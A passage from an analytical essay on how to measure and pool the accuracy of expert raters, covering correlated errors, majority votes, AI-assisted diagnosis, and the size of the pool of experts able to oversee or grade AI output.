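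Item response models, which psychologists developed for exams, estimate the difficulty of each case along with the ability of each rater. A simple one, GLAD, is described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026):

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*αβ*))

Here *α* is the rater's ability and *β* is how easy the case is. The table compares two raters on three cases.

| Rater | Easy case (*β* = 3) | Medium case (*β* = 1.1) | Hard case (*β* = 0.2) |
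|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger (*α* = 2) | 99.8% | 90% | 60% |
| Weaker (*α* = 1) | 95% | 75% | 55% |

The medium case separates the two raters best, which helps when choosing gold items. On the hard case, even the stronger rater is close to guessing. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, extend Dawid and Skene's model further to include not only each item's difficulty but also how well it separates strong raters from weak ones and how easy it is to guess. Each addition requires more ratings per case, but many projects collect only one or two.

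### When raters share the same mistakes

The most serious weakness of these methods is the assumption that raters make unrelated errors. Experts who trained together may have learned the same mistakes, and their agreement on those mistakes will look like skill.

Suppose A is right 90% of the time, while B and C are each right 70% of the time. If all their errors were unrelated, B and C would agree on 58% of cases. But they trained at the same hospital, share many of the same errors and agree on 82%. Each still agrees with A on 66%. The formula now gives:

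(A's edge)² = 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.64 = 0.16

That makes A's estimated accuracy 70%, and the same calculation gives 90% for B and C. This reverses the true ranking, so an employer who trusted the estimates would dismiss A, the best rater, and keep B and C.

Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* that when some raters' errors are linked in ways the model ignores, the accuracy estimates stay biased however many unlabelled cases are collected. Cases with known answers avoid this problem because an employer can score each rater separately.

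Chen and colleagues also propose a partial remedy. They estimate each rater's accuracy many times, each time with a different pair of colleagues, and take the median. This works if most of the pairs make unrelated errors. In a test on real data, they scored the final labels with F1, which combines the share of true positives a method finds with the share of its reported positives that are right. With the same number of cases, the uncorrected method scored 65, the median method 68 and the method with known answers 72.

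The median is a misleading standard if nearly the whole profession has learned the same mistake. Imagine ten pathologists, nine of whom use an outdated rule that gives the wrong answer on a fifth of cases. The tenth knows the rule is wrong, and nobody makes any other errors. Judged against the median, the nine will appear to be right 100% of the time and the tenth 80% of the time, when in fact the tenth is always right and the nine are right 80% of the time.

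### Does similarity to others predict accuracy?

Whether this happens often enough to make agreement useless is an empirical question. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, tested a much simpler measure than Dawid and Skene's, which is how often a rater agrees with each of the other raters on average. If errors are unrelated, the expected gap in this measure between two raters is:

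gap in similarity = gap in accuracy × (*N* − 2)/(*N* − 1) × (2*m* − 1)

*N* is the number of raters and *m* is the average accuracy of the other raters. If *m* is above 50%, more accurate raters should agree more often with the rest. Kurvers and colleagues tested this on four datasets with known correct answers.

| Task | Raters | Cases | Rank correlation between similarity and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
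| Finding breast cancer on mammograms | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Recognising melanoma in images of skin | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
| Forecasting political events | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| Choosing the larger of two cities | 99 people | 1,000 | 0.84 |

These correlations are strong, and the reference answers came from sources other than the raters. The cancer diagnoses came from follow-up or tissue samples. Strong raters resembled one another, while weak raters made different mistakes.

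The lower figure for mammograms may partly reflect the mix of cases. Only 17% of the women had cancer, so similarity depended mostly on how radiologists judged women without cancer, but the accuracy measure weighted sensitivity and specificity equally.

Kurvers and colleagues also used one set of cases to pick the most similar raters and another to test them. About 20 to 30 decisions were enough to pick people who did clearly better than average. That is far fewer than the 80 gold items in the earlier example, but the task is easier. Similarity can show who is probably better than their colleagues but not whether anyone meets a 90% standard.

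The method also failed on the cases where it would have been most valuable, because similar raters were more accurate only when most raters were right. Kurvers and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail if some groups of raters share more errors than others. In the example of A, B and C, the two weaker raters would look best by this measure too.

### Recent tests of expert and AI raters

*m* isn't always above 50%, even for experts. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked 15 experts to predict the results of 50 A/B tests, in which a company shows different users different versions of something, such as a web page, and compares the results. The experts were right 48.5% of the time, no better than chance, and only 49.3% of the time when they were highly confident. They also tended to make the same mistakes. When *m* is about 50%, the last factor in Kurvers and colleagues' formula is about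 zero, so similarity doesn't indicate accuracy. The sample was small, but the result fits an earlier survey of more than 200 practitioners, who on average predicted only 2.3 of 8 such tests correctly.

AI raters also share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI models classified about 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors had been unrelated, the expected number of such items would have been less than one. Dawid and Skene's method would assign a probability near 1 to the wrong answer on those 51 items, and would lower its accuracy estimate for any human expert who got them right.

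In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) show that this can happen even when a method has every rater's accuracy exactly right. In their example with three raters, a method that assumes the raters' errors are unrelated gives the wrong answer a probability close to 1. They also prove that adding more raters doesn't always solve the problem. Their own model, which allows for links between raters' errors, did better than the older methods on three real tasks with six AI models as raters. But no model can detect a mistake that every rater makes from votes alone, because the votes look the same as they would if everyone were right.

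Known answers are therefore still necessary, and an employer has to decide how to use them. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that when known answers are limited, adjusting for every AI rater's errors is usually better than dropping the least accurate raters.

When several human experts judge the same cases in their ordinary work, their agreement with one another can give an early sign of who is weak, at little extra cost. The employer can then reserve some gold items for cases where later evidence proved most experts wrong, such as a mole that most pathologists called harmless but that later spread. These cases can reveal experts whom agreement-based methods mark down for being right when most others are wrong. Because the cases are unusually hard, the employer should keep scores on them separate from its estimate of each expert's everyday accuracy.

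## Can pooling or AI assistance make up for weaker experts?

If an employer tests experts and finds too few who meet the standard, it can combine several weaker experts' judgments or give each expert help from an AI model. Both can raise accuracy, but they help less when experts make the same errors as one another or the model.

### Majority votes

If three raters each answer 75% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 84% of the time. All three are right 42% of the time (0.75³), and exactly two are right another 42% (3 × 0.75² × 0.25).

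| Each rater's accuracy | Majority of three | Majority of five | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 43% | 41% | 38% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% |
| 75% | 84% | 90% | 95% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 99.9% |

Five raters who are each right 75% of the time can replace one who is right 90% of the time, but even nine raters at 60% fall just short of one at 75%. If raters are wrong more often than right, a larger panel is less accurate.

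### When raters share errors

Real experts often make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of *r*, the vote of *n* raters is only as stable as the vote of a smaller number of independent raters:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With a correlation of 0.4 between raters, five raters provide about as much information as two independent ones (5 / 2.6 = 1.9). *Odds Law* (2026) points out that the effective number of raters cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is 2.5 here, however large the panel.

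AI raters also make correlated errors. The nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had an average error correlation of 0.39, which made them worth 2.2 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten models, but even when all ten agreed, they were worth only about 3.5 independent votes. Using models from different families did not eliminate the shared errors.

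The effective number doesn't show how often the majority is right, because that depends on which cases the raters get wrong together. Suppose three-quarters of cases are ordinary and the rest are hard, and each rater is right 91% of the time on the ordinary cases and 27% of the time on the hard ones. Average accuracy is 75%, and the error correlation is about 0.4. A panel of three or five would be right only 78% of the time. A very large panel would be right 75% of the time, because it would get nearly all the ordinary cases right and nearly all the hard ones wrong.

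By contrast, if raters were right 90% of the time on half the cases and 60% on the other half, a large enough panel would get almost everything right. With enough raters, pooling corrects errors on cases that most experts get right, but it adds errors on cases that most experts get wrong.

### Averaging scores

When reviewers give scores, the Spearman-Brown formula shows how reliable their average is:

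reliability of the average = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the reliability of one reviewer's score, measured by the intraclass correlation. If *r* is 0.3, the average score of ten reviewers has a reliability of 0.81.

Grant reviewers may need far more help than that. *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) used reviews of 48 NIH grant proposals by 412 scientists, with about 26 reviewing each proposal. The average score of three reviewers had a reliability of 0.2, which implies about 0.08 for one reviewer. The table applies the formula to this result and to the studies of journals and Norwegian funders described earlier.

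| Type of review | Reliability of one reviewer | Reviewers needed for 0.5 | Reviewers needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal papers | 0.34 | 2 | 8 |
| Norwegian grants | 0.18 to 0.29 | 3 to 5 | 10 to 19 |
| NIH grants | 0.08 | 12 | 48 |

The NIH usually assigns about three reviewers. The last row may be too pessimistic, because the NIH eventually funded all 48 proposals (half only after revision), and proposals of similar quality are harder to rank. Real panels also discuss their disagreements. But even a reliability of 0.8 would only mean that another panel would give similar scores, not that the scores were right.

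### Second opinions on breast biopsies

*Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions* (Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues, 2016) simulated second opinions using the readings of the 115 breast pathologists described earlier. If the first two pathologists agreed, the simulation used their diagnosis. If they disagreed, it added a third and used the majority diagnosis. If all three gave different diagnoses, it used the one of middle severity.

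| When the first pathologist gets a second opinion | Wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Never | 24.7% |
| Only after diagnosing invasive cancer | 23.9% |
| When the pathologist wants one or the laboratory requires it | 19.2% |
| Always | 18.1% |
| Always, and all the pathologists read at least ten breast biopsies a week | 14.3% |

Pooling opinions partly made up for weaker experts. A second opinion from an ordinary colleague reduced errors more than replacing the first pathologist with one who read at least ten breast biopsies a week, since those busier pathologists were still wrong 21.5% of the time on their own. Most US laboratories that have a policy on second opinions require them for new diagnoses of invasive cancer, where they helped least.

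Shared errors removed much of the possible gain from pooling. If the pathologists' errors had been unrelated, at least two of three would have been right on 85% of cases. The simulation reached 82%, partly because it used the middle diagnosis when all three pathologists disagreed. They did so on 12% of atypia readings, and the middle diagnosis was then nearly always atypia, the correct answer. If those cases, 3.6% of the total, had not counted as correct, the figure would be about 78%, close to the result in the example with a correlation of 0.4. More than 34% of atypia diagnoses were still wrong under every strategy.

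The simulated second opinions were also fully independent, but only about half the pathologists said they usually hide their own diagnosis when they ask a colleague for one.

### When a group beats its best member

Pooled judgments can be more accurate than those of the best person in the group. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) found that combining radiologists' readings of mammograms caught more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than relying on a single radiologist, and outperformed the best radiologist in the group. *Combining Dermatologists’ Opinions Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Skin Cancer* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development) reports that pooling the opinions of three dermatologists was enough to beat the best individual, and that accuracy levelled off at about ten dermatologists.

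Groups can also make up for a lack of specialist training. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, combined the lists of possible diagnoses that doctors and medical students gave for online teaching cases. According to The Hospitalist, individuals were right 62.5% of the time and groups of nine 85.6%. Specialists working alone in their own field were right 66.3% of the time, and groups of two 77.7%. If nine independent raters were each right 62.5% of the time on yes-or-no questions, their majority vote would be right only 78% of the time. Pooling probably works better here because people who are wrong name many different diseases, while people who are right name the same one.

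A group can do worse than its best member if the others are much weaker. The Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses* describes a 2016 study in which Ralf Kurvers and other researchers analysed more than 20,000 diagnoses by over 140 doctors. Groups of similarly accurate doctors did better than their best member, but when abilities differed too much, the best doctor did better alone.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best expert alone if that expert is far enough ahead of the others. Suppose rater A is right 90% of the time, B and C are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The majority is then right only 79% of the time. If B and C were each right 75% of the time, the majority would be right 90% of the time, the same as A. Few of the breast pathologists seem to be far enough ahead of their colleagues to beat a majority vote, though a smaller lead would be enough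 if the raters tended to make the same errors.

### Should better experts count for more?

An employer can give A's vote more weight instead of choosing between A and the majority. If errors are unrelated, the best weight for a rater with accuracy *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). This weight is 2.2 for a rater at 90%, 1.1 at 75% and 0.4 at 60%, so A should outvote two raters at 60%. If A were right only 80% of the time and the others 75%, the best weights would give the same result as a simple majority. Weighting therefore matters mainly when experts differ a lot.

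The employer also has to estimate the weights, and scores on a short test partly reflect luck. Cooke's method gives more weight to experts whose ranges are well calibrated and informative. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) tested whether these weights still work on new questions. In each of 33 studies, they set the weights using 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for different splits. The weighted panel scored better than an equally weighted one in 26 of the studies, which would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times.

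The weighted panels did better on Cooke's combined score than panels with equal weights because their ranges were about twice as informative, but their statistical accuracy was only about three-quarters as high. Someone who mainly wants to avoid overconfidence might therefore prefer equal weights.

Critics have other reasons to prefer equal weights. Robert Clemen ran an earlier test on 14 studies, leaving out one question at a time, and performance weights won in only nine, which could easily be luck. Equal weights also need no test questions, and they don't leave the decision to one or two experts whose errors nobody else can offset. They are also safer than weights based on seniority or confidence. *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues, 2024) found that counting family doctors' diagnoses equally was clearly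 better than relying on the average doctor. Seniority did not reliably indicate who was accurate, and confidence did so in only one of two datasets.

But Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, argues that when experts estimate quantities, their errors are sometimes so extreme that adding more estimates to a simple average may not bring it closer to the truth. Taking the median would remove much of this problem. Cooke also has a stake in the argument, having developed performance weighting. The evidence seems to favour dropping clearly weak experts or giving them less weight, and weighting the rest about equally unless the employer has a long record of their accuracy.

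### Does AI help weaker experts most?

Weaker experts have more errors for an AI model to correct, but they may also be worse at telling when the model is wrong.

Early evidence from radiology was discouraging. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI model's predictions. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, even though the model was more accurate than 78% of them. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, and treated them as separate evidence when the model's judgment and their own were based on the same X-ray.

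*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) covers 140 of these radiologists. Neither years of experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted who benefited from it. The paper also shows how luck can make weak experts seem to gain most, since a radiologist who scores badly by chance will probably do better next time with or without AI. Weaker radiologists seemed to gain much more when the researchers measured skill and improvement on the same cases, but the difference was not statistically significant when they used separate cases.

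*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed data from all 227 radiologists and also separated the cases. AI raised average accuracy only from 90.1% to 90.6%. Radiologists who were one standard deviation less accurate gained 0.34 percentage points more, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Among radiologists who were equally well calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy equally well, the difference was 0.69 points and statistically significant. Among equally accurate radiologists, those who were better calibrated gained more.

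The first estimate is half the second because the weaker radiologists, who had more to gain from advice, also tended to be worse calibrated and so were less able to use it. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) found something similar among people studying a technical subject. Skill at questioning and checking the AI predicted who benefited from it, but grades and prior knowledge didn't. People without that skill gained little or did worse.

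Results elsewhere in medicine are mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, lists nine studies in which experts and non-experts gained about equally, six in which non-experts gained more and two in which experts gained more. In *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, less experienced readers generally gained most, but AI did not fully close their gap with experts. Such comparisons group people by experience or training, so they largely avoid the problem of luck. But *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* reports that many studies had only one reader at a given level of experience.

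Newer AI models may help more than the 2019 model used in the radiology experiment. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 randomised study, physicians listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with AI and 62.3% without it.

### Giving AI a separate vote

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary AI advice with a method that keeps the judgments independent. A person and an AI model each judge the case, and if they disagree, a second person decides. This amounts to a majority vote of three in which the AI has one vote.

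The method was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, which included skin cancer diagnoses and judgments of fake videos. In the five that allowed a comparison by skill, its advantage was 8 percentage points for the weakest third of people, 3.2 for the middle third and 1.9 for the strongest. But much of the benefit came from the second person, who broke ties. Weak performers did 17 points better than with AI advice when the tie-breaker was a strong performer, but about one point worse when the tie-breaker was also weak.

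People who disagreed with correct AI advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while an independent tiebreaker sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. But tiebreakers rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received those answers as advice. Using a tiebreaker still worked better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, but it could be the worse choice for an overseer whose main job is to catch an AI system's errors.

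AI advice can also reduce the benefit of pooling, because people who follow the same model will make some of the same mistakes. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from scans. Those who had AI help during training became more accurate, but they shared more errors than those who had it only during the diagnostic task, so combining their judgments helped less. An employer who gives every panel member the same AI model should therefore expect less from pooling, unless the experts record their own judgments before they see the model's.

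## How many credentialed experts can be counted on to oversee AI?

The share of credentialed experts who judge well enough depends on the task, the standard they have to meet and the reference answer used to score them, so no single percentage can answer this question. For example, the same radiologists look much more reliable when held to the standard for finding cancers than when held to the standard for avoiding false alarms.

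### The shares in each field

The table gives the closest measure of a "reliable share" in each field covered so far. It adds firearms examiners, who decide whether bullets and cartridge cases came from a particular gun. Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, tested 173 of them on samples from known guns.

| Task | Share of experts | What those experts did |
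|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, finding cancers | 97% | Had a sensitivity within the recommended range |
| Comparing bullets | 80% | Made no wrong match or wrong exclusion in about 25 comparisons |
| Mammograms, avoiding false alarms | 63% | Had a specificity within the recommended range |
| Code review | 36% | Found both planted flaws when told to look for security problems |
| Estimating unknown quantities | 26% | Gave ranges that passed Cooke's calibration test |
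| Difficult breast biopsies | About 20% | Would match an expert panel on at least 80% of cases |
| Review of medical papers | About 17% | Found at least five of nine planted major errors |
| Fingerprint comparison | 15% | Never ruled out a person who had left the print |
| Bail decisions | About 10% | Did better than a simple algorithm when they overrode it |
| Grading AI output | No estimate | Studies measure agreement between graders, not each grader's accuracy |

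The nine figures average about 40%, but that average is meaningless because the standard differs from row to row. If code reviewers had to find only one of the two flaws to count as reliable, the share would be 72% instead of 36%. The fingerprint figure would be higher if examiners had compared fewer prints, because they would have had fewer chances to make a mistake.

The firearms figure is high partly because "inconclusive" didn't count as an error, so an examiner who answered "inconclusive" every time would have had a perfect record. Examiners gave that answer for about two-thirds of the bullets that came from different guns.

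Other published percentages aren't comparable with these. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) reports that 72 examiners, retested after about seven months, repeated 90% of their decisions, which is a share of decisions, not of examiners. In a Dutch study, *Significant inter- and intra-laboratory variation in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ*, 36 of 46 pathologists gave the lowest grade about as often as the national average, which makes them typical but not necessarily right.

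### From headcount to effective pool

To estimate the effective pool for a particular task, we can multiply three numbers:

effective pool = credential holders × share who work in the relevant specialty × share of those specialists who meet the standard

Suppose 100,000 doctors hold a licence, 5% of them work in the relevant specialty, and 10.6% of those specialists meet the standard. That leaves an effective pool of 530 doctors, or about one in 190 licence holders.

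The second number depends on what counts as working in a specialty. *A machine learning model based on readers’ characteristics to predict their performances* reports that the US requires radiologists to read 960 mammograms every two years, while Australia requires 2,000 a year and European countries 5,000 a year. A radiologist who reads 1,000 a year would therefore count as a specialist only in the US.

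Specialization also matters more for some judgments than for others. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, the seven radiologists who didn't routinely read mammograms found about the same share of cancers as the 21 who did (84% and 85%), but correctly cleared fewer of the cases without cancer (56% and 66%). *Inter-observer variability between general pathologists and a specialist in breast pathology* found that general pathologists agreed well with a specialist on some types of abnormal breast tissue, such as high-grade DCIS, but poorly on others.

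The third number has to come from specialists alone. A test of all licence holders already includes the generalists' weaker results, so the formula would count those results against the pool twice.

The formula also leaves out generalists who meet the standard. There could be many, because there are so many generalists, but they would be hard to find. Suppose the other 95,000 doctors' accuracy on the task follows a bell curve, with an average of 65% and a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. About 590 of them would then be right at least 85% of the time. But about 2,700 would score that high on a 50-item test, so most of them would have passed by luck.

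### A worked example

In another hypothetical example, 1,000 specialists average 75% accuracy on a task, with a standard deviation of 8 points. Their employer wants overseers who are right at least 85% of the time. That standard is 1.25 standard deviations above the average, so about 106 of the 1,000 meet it.

The table shows how many of the 1,000 specialists would qualify. That number depends heavily on the standard and on how much the specialists vary in the quality of their judgment.

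| Standard deviation of true accuracy | Standard of 80% | Standard of 85% | Standard of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 106 | 6 | Fewer than 1 |
| 6 points | 202 | 48 | 6 |
| 8 points | 266 | 106 | 30 |
| 10 points | 309 | 159 | 67 |

The breast pathologists' standard deviation was about 6 points, so the second row may be more realistic than the third for that kind of work. The figures on the right are the least certain, because they depend on the bell curve being accurate far from the average.

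Employers may have to raise the standard as models improve. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that OpenAI's tool scored 59.0 on one of the company's own benchmarks, while physicians' answers scored 43.7. The benchmark tested writing answers rather than grading them, and a physician may recognise a good answer without being able to write one. But an overseer who is right less often than the model will do harm if they overrule it every time they disagree. In the example, raising the standard from 85% to 90% would shrink the pool from 106 to 30.

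So far, the example assumes the employer knows everyone's true accuracy. Suppose the employer relies instead on a 50-item test with a pass mark of 85%. Luck adds random error with a standard deviation of about 6.1 points, which raises the standard deviation of the scores to about 10.1 points. The pass mark is now about one standard deviation above the average, so about 160 people pass. Only about 75 of them meet the standard. The other 85 or so passed by luck, and about 30 people who do meet the standard fail.

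This is less of a problem if the employer mainly cares about average quality. Most of those who passed by luck fall only a little short of the standard, and the average true accuracy of all 160 who passed is almost 85%. It matters much more if each overseer works alone on cases where a mistake is dangerous.

About 120 people would pass a 250-item test, and about 87 of them would meet the 85% standard. If the employer instead kept the 50-item test and raised the pass mark to 90%, roughly 70 people would pass, and about two-thirds of them would meet the standard. But at least half of the people the employer wanted would fail.

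Real tests of experts are often about as short as this one. *Personal and Network Dynamics in Performance of Knowledge Workers* describes an Australian test in which radiologists read 60 mammograms, 20 of which showed cancer. For a radiologist who finds 80% of cancers, luck alone would give the sensitivity score a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. Measuring doctors reliably from their ordinary work also takes time. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* warns that comparing doctors' results to a fixed cutoff can be misleading because cancer is rare in screening and many doctors see few cases.

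### Why selection sometimes achieves little

Testing helps only if the people who do well on the test keep doing well afterward. Suppose 1,000 people take the 50-item test and the employer keeps the top 100 scorers. If true accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 points, those 100 will average about 86% accuracy, compared with 75% for the whole group. If the standard deviation is only 2 points, they will average about 76%.

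Political forecasting, bail decisions and chest X-rays are more like the first case. Researchers found lasting differences between forecasters and between bail judges, and large differences in skill between radiologists, so it matters a great deal who makes the judgments in these fields.

Physicians who grade AI answers may be closer to the second case. Borgohain and Mariathas found that they differ little in leniency, though they may still differ in accuracy. Much of their disagreement seems to come from borderline responses. Physicians disagreed on 38.5% of the cases with the lowest pass rates and 1.9% of those that nearly everyone passed. Some of that gap is inevitable, because graders can't disagree much about a response that almost all of them pass. But if a response is borderline, choosing a different physician won't settle whether it should pass.

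The firearms examiners show that real differences between people can be too specific to one task to help. If all the examiners had been equally likely to make errors, about 70% would have made none on bullets. In fact, 80% made none, so the errors were concentrated among fewer examiners. But of the 34 examiners who made errors on bullets and the 36 who made errors on cartridge cases, six were in both groups, when chance alone would produce about seven.

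Dropping the examiners who misjudged bullets would therefore not have improved the results on cartridge cases, although there were so few errors that the test could have missed a weak correlation between the two kinds of mistake. Monson and colleagues also found that neither years of experience nor type of training predicted who made errors.

### Counting panels instead of people

A strict cutoff also wastes useful judgment. In the example, 894 of the 1,000 specialists fall short of 85%, but about 394 of those are right at least 75% of the time. A majority vote of five such people can be right more than 85% of the time if their errors are unrelated. On this view, the employer should count how many panels it can form. The 1,000 specialists could form 200 panels of five, almost twice the number of individuals who meet the standard, although each decision takes five people's time.

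This count is much smaller when specialists share errors. The next table assumes that everyone is right 75% of the time and that some cases are harder for everyone, which makes their errors correlated. Difficulty is assumed to vary according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities.

| Correlation between errors | Accuracy of a panel of five | Panel size needed for 85% | Panels from 1,000 people |
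|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 5 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 85% | 5 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 13 | 76 |
| 0.4 | 78% | No size is enough | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 specialists could form fewer panels that meet the standard than there are specialists who meet it alone. At 0.4, even a panel of all 1,000 would be right about 80% of the time. The simulated second opinions on breast biopsies were closer to the last row than to the first.

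Adding a second reader also helps less than it would if the two readers' mistakes were independent. *Screening mammography*, a study of breast screening in Denmark's Capital Region, reports that the first reader found 65.6% of cancers and the second 61.6%. If their misses had been unrelated, at least one of them would have flagged 87% of the cancers. Their joint decisions caught 72.0%. The readers probably missed many of the same cancers, but they may also have dismissed some that one of them had flagged. The study's figures for the joint decisions can't separate these two explanations.

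When most experts find the same cases hard, a panel can't replace the few who get those cases right.

### How AI developers choose their experts

AI developers publish little about how many experts they turn away. HealthBench had 262 physicians, 186 of whom graded responses, but those totals don't show how many others applied. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues report that OpenAI selected fewer than 10% of applicants to contribute tasks. Its researchers then read all the early tasks, promoted people to reviewer if their work was consistently good, and promoted the best reviewers again.

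This process mostly selected people for their careers and for writing good tasks. OpenAI recruited additional experts to grade the results, and these graders often disagreed.

Some smaller projects report both the number of candidates and the number accepted. *AgenticVBench* (2026) tests AI on video production, *SafeTutors* (2026) tests it on tutoring, and *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026) evaluates videos that explain research papers. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the researchers chose between whole teams of annotators, who checked whether AI output met set criteria.

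| Project | Main hurdle | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Career record, interview, background check, training and quiz | Fewer than 10% of applicants |
| *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* | Highest accuracy in a pilot | One of four teams for research tasks, one of five for coding |
| *AgenticVBench* | Relevant experience in video production | 20 of about 50 candidates |
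| *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* | 7 of 10 background questions right | 24 of 35 students |
| *SafeTutors* | Ten-item test | 24 of 33 crowd workers |

We can't use these rates to estimate the effective pool. If twice as many people apply for the same number of places, the acceptance rate halves even if the applicants are just as good. Also, the last two rows describe students and crowd workers rather than credentialed experts.

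The tests in the last two rows are also very short. A ten-item test with a pass mark of eight can keep out people who are guessing, but it can't identify excellent judges. If the 1,000 specialists in the example took one, about 530 would pass, and only about 95 of those would truly meet the 85% standard. All three annotators with PhDs passed the *SafeTutors* test, but three people who were each right 75% of the time would all get at least eight out of ten about one time in seven.

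OpenAI used a somewhat longer test for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), in which people checked the reasoning in AI models' solutions to mathematics problems. Candidates had to match the researchers' answers on at least 75% of 30 questions. Someone who would normally match them 65% of the time would pass about one time in eight. OpenAI kept checking people's work afterwards and removed those who did badly, which would catch some of the people who had passed by luck.

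Companies that hire professionals tend to combine tests with interviews. For *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025), Mercor interviewed experts for 30 to 45 minutes, paid the promising ones to take a one- to two-hour assessment, and later dropped people who underperformed. The assessment tested whether they could write good questions and grading criteria, which isn't the same as judging answers correctly. Mercor reports that 137 experts worked on the project, but not how many failed or left.

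*ProfBench* (2025) required a PhD, an MBA or equivalent work experience, and still tested candidates on their field and on the task. *Xpertbench* (2026) gave candidates an exam and a trial assignment, and a senior expert reviewed the results. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) left skill tests, interviews and checks of past employers to the companies that supplied the experts.

Screening experts may improve agreement, but the evidence is weak. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) used 182 legal and finance professionals who had passed a résumé check and a qualification test. When two of them graded the same AI answers, their agreement (kappa) was 0.59, compared with about 0.38 for the HealthBench physicians. The two studies also differed in their criteria and mix of answers, and either difference could explain the gap.

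According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies train their models, OpenAI chose about 40 contractors for its 2022 InstructGPT model partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. OpenAI gave no such details for GPT-4. Choosing people this way makes sense when the goal is to match the researchers' preferences, but on factual questions it also favors people who share the researchers' mistakes.

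Strict selection can also leave too few people to form a panel. For *Eye of Judgement* (2025), a test of Russian-language AI models, supervisors tested candidates against reference answers and read their comments when the scores differed. They kept only the strong candidates, which left two annotators for each item, enough to reveal a disagreement but not to settle it by majority vote.
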